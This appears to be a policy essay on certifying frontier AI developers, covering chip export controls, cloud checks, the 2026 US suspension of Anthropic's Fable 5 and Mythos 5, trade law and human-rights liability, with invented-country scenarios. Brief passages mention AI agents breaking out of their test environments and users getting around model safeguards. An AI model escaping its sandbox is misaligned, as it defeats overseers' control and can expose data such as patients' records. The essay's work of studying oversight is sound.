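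Milton Mueller argues in his book that ICANN's history has lessons for AI, according to Georgia Tech, and he sees AI prompting the same anxieties and urgent calls for regulation that the internet prompted in the mid-1990s. But he doubts that "AI" is a sensible thing to govern. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he describes it as part of an ecosystem of computers, networks, data and software, with no distinctive problem of its own. His abstract for a related paper, *It's just distributed computing*, adds that large machine-learning applications have existed since the rise of the internet and provoked the same policy concerns.

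Mueller is right that a body with authority over everything people call AI would have no clear limits, and ICANN's experience suggests that clear limits matter. His argument is less persuasive against certifying frontier developers. A certifier does not need a theory of AI to check whether a company isolated a model during a test. Agents that break out of their test environments, as some did in 2026, are also a newer problem than search engines or spam filters. *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix, 2025) notes that Mueller helped shape the institutions he writes about, which gives him unusual knowledge of them and perhaps some attachment to self-government.

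Some writers would model AI governance on the internet's wider network of institutions rather than on ICANN. The Atlantic Council wants AI institutes to cooperate as the internet's separate organisations do, with common incident reports and shared evaluation methods but no central authority. This could start soon, and regional institutes could test models in languages that American and British evaluators neglect. But internet organisations cooperate partly because a network that can't connect to others is nearly useless. AI institutes lack that incentive because they can still test models without sharing their results.

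Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, supports a more limited plan in *A critical and timely question*. It would create a new .agent domain for AI agents that deal with the public. Owners would register their agents much as they register websites, and would accept requirements that include transparency. Dyson discloses that she advises the foundation behind the plan.

The plan for a domain ending for AI agents suits ICANN better than model testing would, because it deals with domain names. ICANN cannot regulate services that use domain names, but its bylaws let it make and enforce contracts that contain public-interest commitments, so the registry running the ending could set conditions for its customers. An honest company might value an ending that told people who was responsible for its agent, but a criminal could still register an agent under .com or give it no domain name at all.

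## Control of compute and model access

Developers could not easily ignore an AI certifier if they needed its certificate to get something scarce, such as the chips to train a model or permission to offer one abroad. Governments and companies already control access to these, and they rarely ask about certificates. In June 2026 the US government used export rules against Anthropic, which then took its two most advanced models offline worldwide.

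### Chip exports

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. Large training runs are also hard to hide. By Belfield's figures, the largest run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people.

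The US government has the most control over exports of advanced chips. American companies design the leading chips, and the Taiwanese factories that make them depend on American technology. Since October 2022 the government has required a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to other countries. It could refuse licences for sales to uncertified countries.

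Other exporters would also have to refuse to sell. Trager and colleagues point to the groups of states that control exports of missile technology and dangerous chemicals. These groups have a "no undercut" policy, which makes it hard for a buyer refused by one member to buy from another.

Smuggling is a more persistent problem. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. On the same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of the smuggled models, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. A certificate tied to export licences would lose much of its value if the exporting government sold exceptions.

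### A register of chip owners

Manufacturers know whom they sold chips to, and cloud companies know which chips they own, but nobody keeps a complete international record. Trager and colleagues suggest a register that gives every specialised AI chip a unique number. Belfield would start the same way, then track chips from owner to owner with random audits, and later build checks into the chips.

A certifier could require states to keep a register of chips, which inspectors could check by sampling. If an owner registered 4,000 chips and secretly sold 200 of them, an inspector who asked to see 60 chosen at random from the register would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

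The register would show who owns a chip but not how it is being used. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send calculations to chips at random. A chip that doesn't return a result in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing else about the work. Chips sold before the register began would remain a gap in its coverage for years. Governments may also hesitate to give an international body such detailed information about their computing capacity.

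### Cloud providers' customer checks

A company that can't import chips can rent them in another country. Cloud providers decide whom to serve, and governments have been slow to regulate those decisions. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train powerful models. The rule was still not final when the Biden administration left office a year later.

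American export controls may not cover renting computing power remotely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access, was still before Congress in June 2026.

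A state could require its cloud providers to check that any customer renting a very large number of chips comes from a certified country. Providers could do this without reading the customer's data, because they already know how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But a customer can evade the check by renting through a shell company or by dividing the work among several providers, so that each sees only a modest job.

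### Release to users

Developers decide who can use their models. They can keep a model inside the company, offer it to chosen customers, sell access to everyone, or publish the weights, which they can't then recall.

Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually approve or refuse a model's release based on independent tests. If the results were bad, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. A certificate could serve as the approval. But a developer could avoid the rule by using a model only internally. Banned users could buy access through a reseller, or train their own model on the original model's answers.

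The approval would also be of little use if someone stole the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met even the third level, at which a company could probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees from stealing weights.

### Evaluators' access to the internals

Evaluators may be allowed to query a model, or to inspect some or all of its internal workings. If they can also train it further, they may find abilities that ordinary queries did not reveal. A full copy of the weights would let them do all of this independently, but each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

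The developer controls each of these steps, usually under a voluntary agreement. A certifier could set a minimum level of access and withdraw the certificate from a developer that refused it. A developer could cheat most easily by giving the evaluator a safer version of the model than the one it sells. To check for this, the evaluator could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested with one taken from the weights running on the developer's servers, but it would need permission to inspect those servers.

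### One operator tries all three routes

Velmora, the invented country with the lax regulator, has lost its certificate. A data-centre operator there orders 4,000 of the newest chips. The operator has broken no rules, but the exporting country refuses the export licence.

The refusal stops an open purchase, but the operator could still buy older chips or ask a broker in a certified neighbouring country to order the 4,000 chips and pass them on. With a register, an inspector would probably find the broker's racks empty, but only after the chips had reached Velmora.

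The operator then tries to rent 4,000 chips abroad for 90 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the training run uses 40% of that, the total is:

4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

If cloud providers had to refuse uncertified customers above 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, a customer could evade the rule by splitting a training run among providers. For example, it could divide a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations equally among three providers, each of which would see only about 4 × 10²⁴ and could accept the work. Training across three sites would be slower and more awkward, but perhaps worth it. Trager and colleagues anticipate this evasion and want providers to report frontier training to regulators, who could then add the pieces together. A threshold of 10²⁴ would catch each piece separately, along with many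 harmless customers.

Finally, the operator gives up on training and asks to use a finished model. The developer blocks Velmoran accounts, so the operator either finds a foreign reseller or downloads an open model and runs it on its older chips. AISI found that recent open models were only four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, so the block may delay the operator by some months at most. The block also cuts off every Velmoran hospital and university that used the closed model.

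Rules on chips and cloud computing could therefore make it much harder for Velmora to train a dangerous new model. They would do little about misuse of an existing model, where what the evaluators find before release matters more.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, Anthropic decided for itself who could use its most dangerous models. It had limited access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions. UN Today criticised this choice because no government or international body oversaw it.

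Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave a smaller group Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires a licence for access by any foreign national | No customers | No customers |
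| 26 June | Commerce Department exempts "trusted partners" | More than 100 US institutions | No customers |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls | Anthropic may restore access | Anthropic may restore access |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Mayer Brown explains that the company could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

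The letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and a worldwide licence requirement based on a risk from particular countries had no precedent. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers.

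On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to the institutions named in an annex to his letter and to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the institutions included major companies and government agencies, but Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that it was unclear which ones. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

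CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that the department lifted the remaining controls four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. It restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July. DW reports that the department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change.

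### Was the government right?

The government's concern was serious because Amazon and other companies had warned that users could get around the models' safeguards, and a model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them would be valuable to a hostile intelligence service. Semafor also reports that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. A Commerce Department spokesman said that the government had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Switching the model off would not have undone the damage once a foreign service had used it to find a flaw, which is a reasonable argument for acting before investigating.

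Anthropic replied that the government had shown it only a narrow technique for getting Fable 5 to find known, minor flaws. In July, Anthropic (2026) said the other models it tested could do the same, including much weaker ones and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. It still worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the behaviour. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government's letter gave no details that would let an outsider check who was right.

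Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing its safeguards. No tester found a method that defeated the safeguards broadly. The order would have overridden even a certificate that accurately reported those results.

Critics' main objection is that a few people made a decision that affected many others. Accascina (2026), a former official of the UN Development Programme, points out in *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* that the approved partners were American while the technology affects people everywhere, so a single national administration decided which populations got access. European officials complained about their new dependence on Washington. Uppsala University (2026) lists dependency among the concerns for countries like Sweden, which cannot build frontier models alone. Digital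 Watch calls reliance on frontier providers a strategic vulnerability if even allied institutions can lose access overnight, but accepts that few countries could build a substitute.

Some also suspect political motives. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* links the order to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the US Department of Defense over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and argues that the government was making a public example of the company. This is less convincing as a full explanation because the government also restricted OpenAI, a competitor. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and divided it into restricted tiers, and describes the whole policy as having "few rules or transparency".

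### Chips and models are not domain names

ICANN can treat domain names as it does partly because they are plentiful. If somebody else owns the name a company wants, the company can register a slightly different one for a few dollars. A frontier developer that can't get chips has no comparable alternative, and every chip it does get is unavailable to others.

| | Domain names | Compute | Model weights |
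|---|---|---|---|
| Can several people use the same one at once? | No, each name has one holder | Only by dividing its capacity | Yes, each with a full copy |
| Who controls the supply? | ICANN and the registries | A few manufacturers, cloud companies and governments | The developer, until someone else has a copy |
| Can the controller take it back? | Yes, by changing a record | Rented chips easily, sold chips rarely | A hosted model easily, copied weights never |

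ICANN took over a list of top-level internet domains that everybody was already using, but compute belongs to companies and states that would have to be persuaded, paid or forced to follow a certifier's decisions. The US government can't transfer control of Nvidia to a certifier the way it gave up its contract with ICANN.

Some lessons from internet governance still apply. Disconnecting Russia from the internet would have hurt ordinary users, and blocking a model for all foreigners hurts them too. When ICANN ended RegisterFly's accreditation, it had customers' domain names moved to another company. A certifier that withdraws a model's certificate should likewise give hospitals and other dependent users time to move to another model, unless the danger is immediate. During the June suspension, customers had no warning but could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed available.

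Independent review is also still useful, but it would have to be much faster than ICANN's, whose panels are supposed to take up to six months. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. A reviewer would need to be able to suspend an unjustified order within days, even if a full decision took longer.

### What trade law allows

Refusing to trade with uncertified countries could lead to a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In an appendix, Trager and colleagues list the four factors a WTO panel may consider when deciding whether a restriction is necessary: how important the protected interest is, how much the restriction helps protect it, how severely the restriction limits trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

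Public safety would easily satisfy the first point, and Trager and colleagues think its importance would help justify a severe restriction. The other two depend on how states design the ban. If smugglers supplied Velmora with all the chips it wanted, the ban would contribute little. If directly inspecting Velmora's only developer would reduce the risk as much, a ban on the whole country would look excessive. South Korea lost a case in 2000 over a rule requiring shops to sell imported and domestic beef separately. It said the rule prevented fraud, but it used ordinary checks to police similar frauds.

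Even a necessary restriction must not discriminate arbitrarily. In 2005, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the United States could have good moral reasons to ban online gambling from abroad, but ruled against it on discrimination because it had not shown that it applied the same ban to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. Members of an AI scheme that punished Velmora but excused an equally lax United States would be in a similar position.

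States can also invoke the essential security exception, which covers action that a state "considers necessary". In 2019, a WTO panel decided that it could review some of the conditions for using this exception, a view the United States rejects. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. Trade law would therefore give a country like Velmora little practical protection.

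### Should the standard-setter also control access?

In June, the Commerce Department set the standard, judged the evidence, chose the recipients and decided when to stop. Six days after the order, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria the department had used, whether it had tested other models against them, and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

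One argument for having a single international body write the standard, keep the chip register and allocate the chips is that it could act on a violation as soon as it found one. When these powers are separate, each government has to decide whether to act when an audit finds a violation, and some will find reasons to wait.

A body that both wrote the tests and allocated chips would face heavy pressure over the tests. States that needed the chips would lobby for an easier pass mark, and their rivals would lobby for a harder one to keep chips from them. Trager and colleagues separate these powers by having the International AI Organization certify states while its members control trade. This is safer because a government trying to change the outcome would have to influence two sets of officials.

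However, Trager and colleagues expect the certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, since exporting states will have other conditions. Velmora could hire inspectors, repeat its developer's tests, win back the certificate and still get no chips, so its government would have much less reason to try. Exporting states could at least promise certified countries a written reason for any refusal and a quick review.

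Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is different from choosing who gets it. Even the companies accept some government control over release. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent legal process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA.

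Somebody may still have to choose customers for a model like Mythos 5. Giving it first to people who defend power grids and hospitals lets them fix flaws before attackers find them. A certifier could publish criteria for such defenders, so that a hospital network in Kenya could qualify on the same terms as one in Ohio. The government could still refuse a particular customer, but would have to explain why.

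Accascina proposes a small UN unit to test models before release, under voluntary agreements like those developers have with Britain and the United States. The unit would give the other 191 UN members some assurance about models they can't examine themselves, but it would not have helped them in June, when they wanted access and the US government had the final say.

### Would certification entrench today's leaders?

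If access to new chips required a certificate, companies that already own hundreds of thousands of chips would keep them. A newcomer would have to earn the certificate first, and a newcomer in an uncertified country could not apply. Belfield explicitly takes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. That treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons but bars all other members from having them, which is why India has refused to sign it.

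Belfield replies that a high computing threshold would exempt most developers, and that the few companies able to afford a run above it would find compliance cheap compared with the run itself. This is persuasive for small companies, which couldn't build a frontier model anyway, but less so for states. A country that wanted its own frontier developer in ten years would depend on the approval of countries that already had one.

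The current system does not help newcomers much either. The United States already decides which countries can buy the best chips, and its list of trusted partners in June was entirely American. With a published standard, outsiders would at least know what they had to do. Whether this gives them a real chance depends on who can change the standard, and on whether meeting it lets them obtain chips or only rent someone else's model.

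Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration* makes a similar point about the UN, arguing that spreading AI use and reducing the power of the companies that own AI are different goals. If certified countries received cheap access to American models, more people would benefit, but the same few companies would still own the chips. Changing that would require members to reserve some new chips for certified newcomers or pay for shared data centres. The leading states would find either much harder to accept than a common safety test.

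## Who answers for human rights

People harmed by a certified AI model may have several organisations to blame and no right to sue any of them. The usual guide to what states and companies owe them is the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under its 31 principles, states must protect people from abuse by companies, and companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government does. Victims need a remedy, such as compensation, an apology or an order to stop the abuse.

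The principles are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations. A state isn't automatically responsible for human rights abuse by a private company, but it breaches its existing obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress that abuse. A company's responsibility under the principles is separate from its legal liability, which depends mostly on national law. A developer can therefore fall short of the principles without breaking any law a victim could use.

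Under one of the principles, states keep their human-rights obligations when they act through an international institution. Under another, industry and multistakeholder schemes based on human-rights standards should give affected people a way to complain. A certifier that tested only for cyber and biological weapons capabilities could argue that its standards aren't about human rights, and so avoid setting up a complaints process.

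### What due diligence requires of a developer

Under the United Nations principles, human-rights due diligence is a continuing process in which a company assesses its effects on human rights, acts on its findings to prevent harm, checks whether its response worked and reports the results. Unlike ordinary risk management, which deals with risks to the company itself, it must cover risks to other people, including those who could never afford to sue.

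For a frontier developer, this work starts with the training data. The company needs to know whose private information the data contains, and whether some groups appear in it mostly as suspects in crime reports. It also needs to consider the people who label the data. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. A developer is still responsible when it hires through a contractor, and should use whatever influence it has, for example by writing decent pay and counselling into the contract. If that fails, it should consider ending the contract, but only after asking what would happen to the workers.

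Before release, the developer should consult groups the model could harm, in languages they speak, and measure whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Tests can also violate rights. For example, an agent that breaks out of its test environment and into a health service's network could expose patients' records before anyone outside the company has used the model.

No company can examine every use of a general-purpose model in advance, and the principles allow it to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk. Policing, border control and welfare payments are obvious candidates. A developer that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible. For example, it should address wrongful arrests before insulting answers, because an innocent person can't get back time spent in prison.

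### Why a safety certificate proves little about rights

A safety certificate could be accurate without showing whether the developer respects human rights. Most proposals for certifying frontier AI cover a short list of dangers, whereas a company's responsibility covers all internationally recognised rights, from privacy to fair treatment at work. For example, a developer could train a model on stolen medical records and still prove that the model won't help anyone build a weapon.

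A model's effect on rights also depends on who uses it. The same model can translate for patients in a hospital and rank suspects for a police force, and an assessor who tests it before release does not see either use. The United Nations commentary warns companies not to assume that due diligence by itself will free them from liability. A certificate that covers only a small part of due diligence should protect them less than full due diligence would.

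Safety measures can conflict with rights. Reading customers' conversations to catch a few bioterrorists invades everyone else's privacy, and releasing a model only to selected institutions in one country can leave hospitals elsewhere without the same protection. A developer might have good reasons for both, but a safety assessor has no particular reason to check whether the developer considered the people these measures disadvantage.

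### The state that uses a model and the state that hosts its developer

When a police force uses a model built abroad, the force's own state has the clearest legal duty, because its officials are making the arrests. In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the police. A certificate that did not cover bias would presumably not excuse them either.

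A victim who fails in the national courts may be able to take the case to an international body. The European Court of Human Rights can order a state to pay compensation, and in 2023 it ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a man who had protested peacefully in the Moscow metro. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, so he had little chance of being paid. The UN Human Rights Committee also hears complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted the procedure, which the United States and China have not.

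The state that hosts the developer has a weaker duty. According to the United Nations commentary, human-rights law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbids it. A 2017 French law requires the largest companies to publish plans for preventing abuses, including abroad, and lets victims sue if a company's failure to do so harms them. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, is probably too small to be covered. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies also run contact points for complaints about companies, but these mostly offer mediation and cannot order compensation.

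### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A new treaty could strengthen these duties. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Under the convention, people should be able to complain to an authority, obtain an effective remedy and learn enough about an AI system to contest its decisions. However, a state must provide remedies only as far as its other international obligations already require them. Each party also needs an independent body with the powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance.

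The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. No EU country had signed separately, so the three Council of Europe ratifications will probably have to come from non-EU members such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain. Even if all the missing ratifications arrived on 15 December, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

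Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's purpose. It also reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a binding treaty that so far mostly lets governments show their support. Ratification often requires a parliamentary vote and new national rules. Governments may also be wary of the conference of parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor how they carry it out.

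The convention is less strict about private companies than about public authorities. A state must apply it in full to its own authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, including a company that runs a system for the police. For other companies, a state can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this distinction between public and private users to the convention's negotiation within the Council of Europe. The EU's declaration relies on the AI Act to cover companies that sell or use AI in the EU, so it offers little to someone in Kenya harmed by a European model.

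The exemptions matter even more for frontier developers. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. Much of what a certifier of development practices would examine happens at that stage. The convention also excludes national defence entirely. States need not apply it when protecting national security, although they must still follow human-rights law. A government that regards a minority as a security threat would have an obvious reason to use this exemption.

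The convention does not create a court or let individuals complain to an international body. Parties are supposed to settle disputes with one another by negotiation. The convention would help victims mainly by giving them a national authority that had to accept their complaints and had enough information to investigate them.

### What a developer owes in law

A developer's legal duties come mostly from national laws on discrimination, data protection, negligence and defective products. Victims can sue if those laws cover both the company and the kind of harm. The EU's new product liability rules, for example, cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and make it easier to claim for injuries, damaged property or lost data. Someone who spent two nights in a cell because of a false match would have no claim under these rules unless she suffered a medically recognised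 injury.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should help to put it right. A company whose product is linked to the harm only through a customer's conduct should use its influence to stop the abuse, but doesn't have to provide the remedy. Developers will prefer to describe themselves as merely linked, and a victim will struggle to prove otherwise without the company's records. The United Nations commentary lists unequal access to information among the barriers to justice, along with legal costs and a shortage of willing lawyers.

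### Can a victim sue the assessor?

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received breast implants in 2008 made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. Two years later, French authorities discovered that the company had been using cheap industrial silicone. Schmitt had the implants removed in 2012. The manufacturer was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. TÜV, a German firm, had assessed the manufacturer's quality system under EU law. It had announced its visits in advance and had never tested an implant or examined the business records that, Schmitt argued, would have exposed the fraud.

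In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice decided that an assessor had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But an assessor with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. The court also decided that the assessor's role was to protect patients, but it left national law to determine when a patient could claim damages from a careless assessor.

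Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court a few months later because the judges saw no evidence that should have made TÜV suspicious. But in 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld a finding that TÜV had been negligent, in a case involving thousands of women. Whether a victim received compensation could therefore depend on where she sued, even though TÜV had assessed the same manufacturer under the same European rules.

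Suing an AI assessor over a violation of rights would probably be harder. The implants failed in the way the assessment was supposed to prevent, but an assessor who certifies that a model resists cyber misuse has not promised anybody that the model is unbiased. A standard could make the assessor's duties clearer. EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical-device manufacturers at least once every five years, and an AI standard could similarly specify which records an assessor must read. It could also require assessors to carry insurance against claims by third parties, which would matter if the developer went bankrupt.

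### The people who write the standard

The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2023) published a study of how technical standards for digital technologies affect human rights, after the Human Rights Council asked it to consult experts on the subject. The study found that committees writing such standards often lack human-rights expertise, and that fees, closed procedures and the time involved keep many people out. Its advice to governments includes not endorsing standards that could put human rights at risk, according to the IETF's *UN report calls for new era for digital governance*.

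The UN study gives governments a reason to ask about human rights before they make a standard compulsory, but it does not give victims a claim against a standards organisation. In July 2023, the Human Rights Council added language on the need for a human-rights perspective in standard-setting to a resolution on new technologies (Global Partners Digital, 2023). CADE's *Tech and Human Rights Study* (2025) recommends considering rights while a committee is designing the standard, because technical choices can affect matters such as privacy and access for disabled people.

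A standard telling developers to "respect equality" would be as hard to check as one telling them to test for cyber capability. At a meeting on standards organised with OHCHR, the Global Network Initiative heard a suggestion that a taxonomy of human rights would help engineers understand what campaigners wanted. For AI, a usable requirement might be to publish the false-match rate for each ethnic group and explain any large difference. Somebody would still have to decide how large a difference is too large, which is both a political and a technical question.

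In 2016, ICANN added to its bylaws a core value of "respecting internationally recognized human rights as required by applicable law". It took effect only in 2019, after ICANN had approved a framework for interpreting it. The value creates no obligation outside ICANN's mission or beyond existing law, and does not require ICANN to enforce anyone else's human-rights duties. It is useful for challenging ICANN's own decisions, but it would not oblige ICANN to act against a registrar that exposed a dissident's address. An AI certifier that copied it would accept responsibility for its own conduct but very little for that of the developers it certified.

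The Global Network Initiative goes further, but in the narrower field of government demands for censorship or users' data. Companies, campaigners, academics and investors founded it in 2008 to deal with such demands. Independent assessors review how a member company has handled them. A board that includes all four groups then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the initiative's principles and is improving over time. In the 2018–19 assessments, the board decided that all 11 companies met this standard.

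This result could mean that careful companies join or that the test is easy. The board judges a company's efforts, so a favourable decision does not mean that the company respected every user's rights. Secrecy laws can also prevent assessors from seeing some government demands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left in 2013 because it no longer believed that companies were free to discuss surveillance. Still, the assessments show that companies will let outsiders examine sensitive human-rights cases, which a frontier developer might otherwise claim is impossible.

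### International organisations and their immunity

A certifier set up by states could break international law. In 2011, the UN's International Law Commission, a group of legal experts, adopted articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under these articles, an organisation is responsible if its conduct breaches one of its international obligations, and it must then make full reparation. It can also be responsible for knowingly helping a state break international law. Member states don't become responsible just by belonging, but they may if they use the organisation to get around their own obligations.

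The articles are not a treaty, and some of them go beyond settled law. They also help only if the organisation was bound by an obligation that it breached. Most human-rights treaties are open only to states, so a new AI certifier might have few clear obligations unless its charter created some. Even if it breached one, the articles do not give individuals anywhere to bring a claim.

National courts often can't hear the claim either, because international organisations have immunity. Immunity is useful because without it, a government could use its own courts to punish a certifier for failing its developer in an audit. But it also blocks claims by victims. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the disease killed nearly 10,000 people, and American courts dismissed a lawsuit by victims because the UN was immune.

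The US Supreme Court limited some international organisations' immunity in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, had helped to finance a power plant in Gujarat, India. *Supreme Court Limits the Immunity of International Organizations* (Crowell & Moring, 2019) describes the claimants as farmers, fishermen and villagers who lived near the plant and said it caused pollution. The IFC claimed absolute immunity, but the court rejected this by seven votes to one (Kim, 2019, *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*). It ruled that under American law, international organisations have the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities connected with the United States.

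The court did not decide whether the IFC had wronged the villagers. It also left unclear which activities are commercial, and suggested that some development loans might not be. Freshfields' *Supreme Court Limits Immunity of International Organizations* (2019) adds that the ruling does not affect immunities in an organisation's own charter, so the UN remains largely protected. The villagers eventually lost. Lower courts found that their case was mainly about what had happened in India, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear it again.

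An AI certifier that sold certificates to companies might count as commercial, whereas one that audited governments would look more like a regulator. A certifier's founders could remove the doubt by writing immunity into its charter, and most governments would probably want to. If they do, they should have to give people another way to complain. The European Court of Human Rights treated the availability of a reasonable alternative as an important factor when it accepted the European Space Agency's immunity in 1999. But it accepted the UN's immunity in a 2013 case about the Srebrenica massacre even though the victims' families had no such alternative.

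### A wrongful arrest in Kestria

In Kestria, an invented country, the police buy software that searches their records and social media for likely gang members. A local company built it on a certified frontier model from a foreign developer. The police run it on a million residents, 100,000 of whom belong to a minority. One person in 1,000 is in a gang, in both the minority and the majority, and the software finds 90% of these gang members. It also wrongly flags 1% of non-members in the majority and 5% of non-members in the minority.

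| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Gang members correctly flagged | 810 | 90 |
| People wrongly flagged | 8,991 | 4,995 |
| Chance that a flagged person is in a gang | 8.3% | 1.8% |

The software is right about 98.6% of residents, so it might pass a standard based only on overall accuracy. But it is five times as likely to flag an innocent member of the minority as an innocent member of the majority. The police arrest one of the people wrongly flagged, a nurse called Dara, and hold her for two nights. To her, it looks like a single mistake, and she cannot see the error rates that would support her case. The equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

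The developer's certificate covers cyber and biological weapons capabilities, and it is accurate. However, the assessor's files include a letter from a campaign group about similar errors in another country. The developer had received the letter four months before Kestria bought the software and had not replied.

Dara's strongest claim is against the police, who owe her compensation and a corrected record, and should stop using the software until they have checked it. The local company built a discriminatory product and should help pay her compensation. The developer could normally argue that only its customer's work linked it to the arrest, but the letter weakens that argument. The developer should at least investigate and, if necessary, cut off access for this use. The assessor probably owes Dara nothing in law. Under the reasoning in Schmitt's case, it had to act on evidence that the developer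 might be failing the standard, but the standard did not cover bias.

What the certifier owes her depends on who runs it.

| Type of certifier | Its duty to Dara | Where she could complain | What might follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental | Probably none directly, though its members keep their own duties | Her government, or an internal process if the charter creates one | A review of the developer's national regulator |
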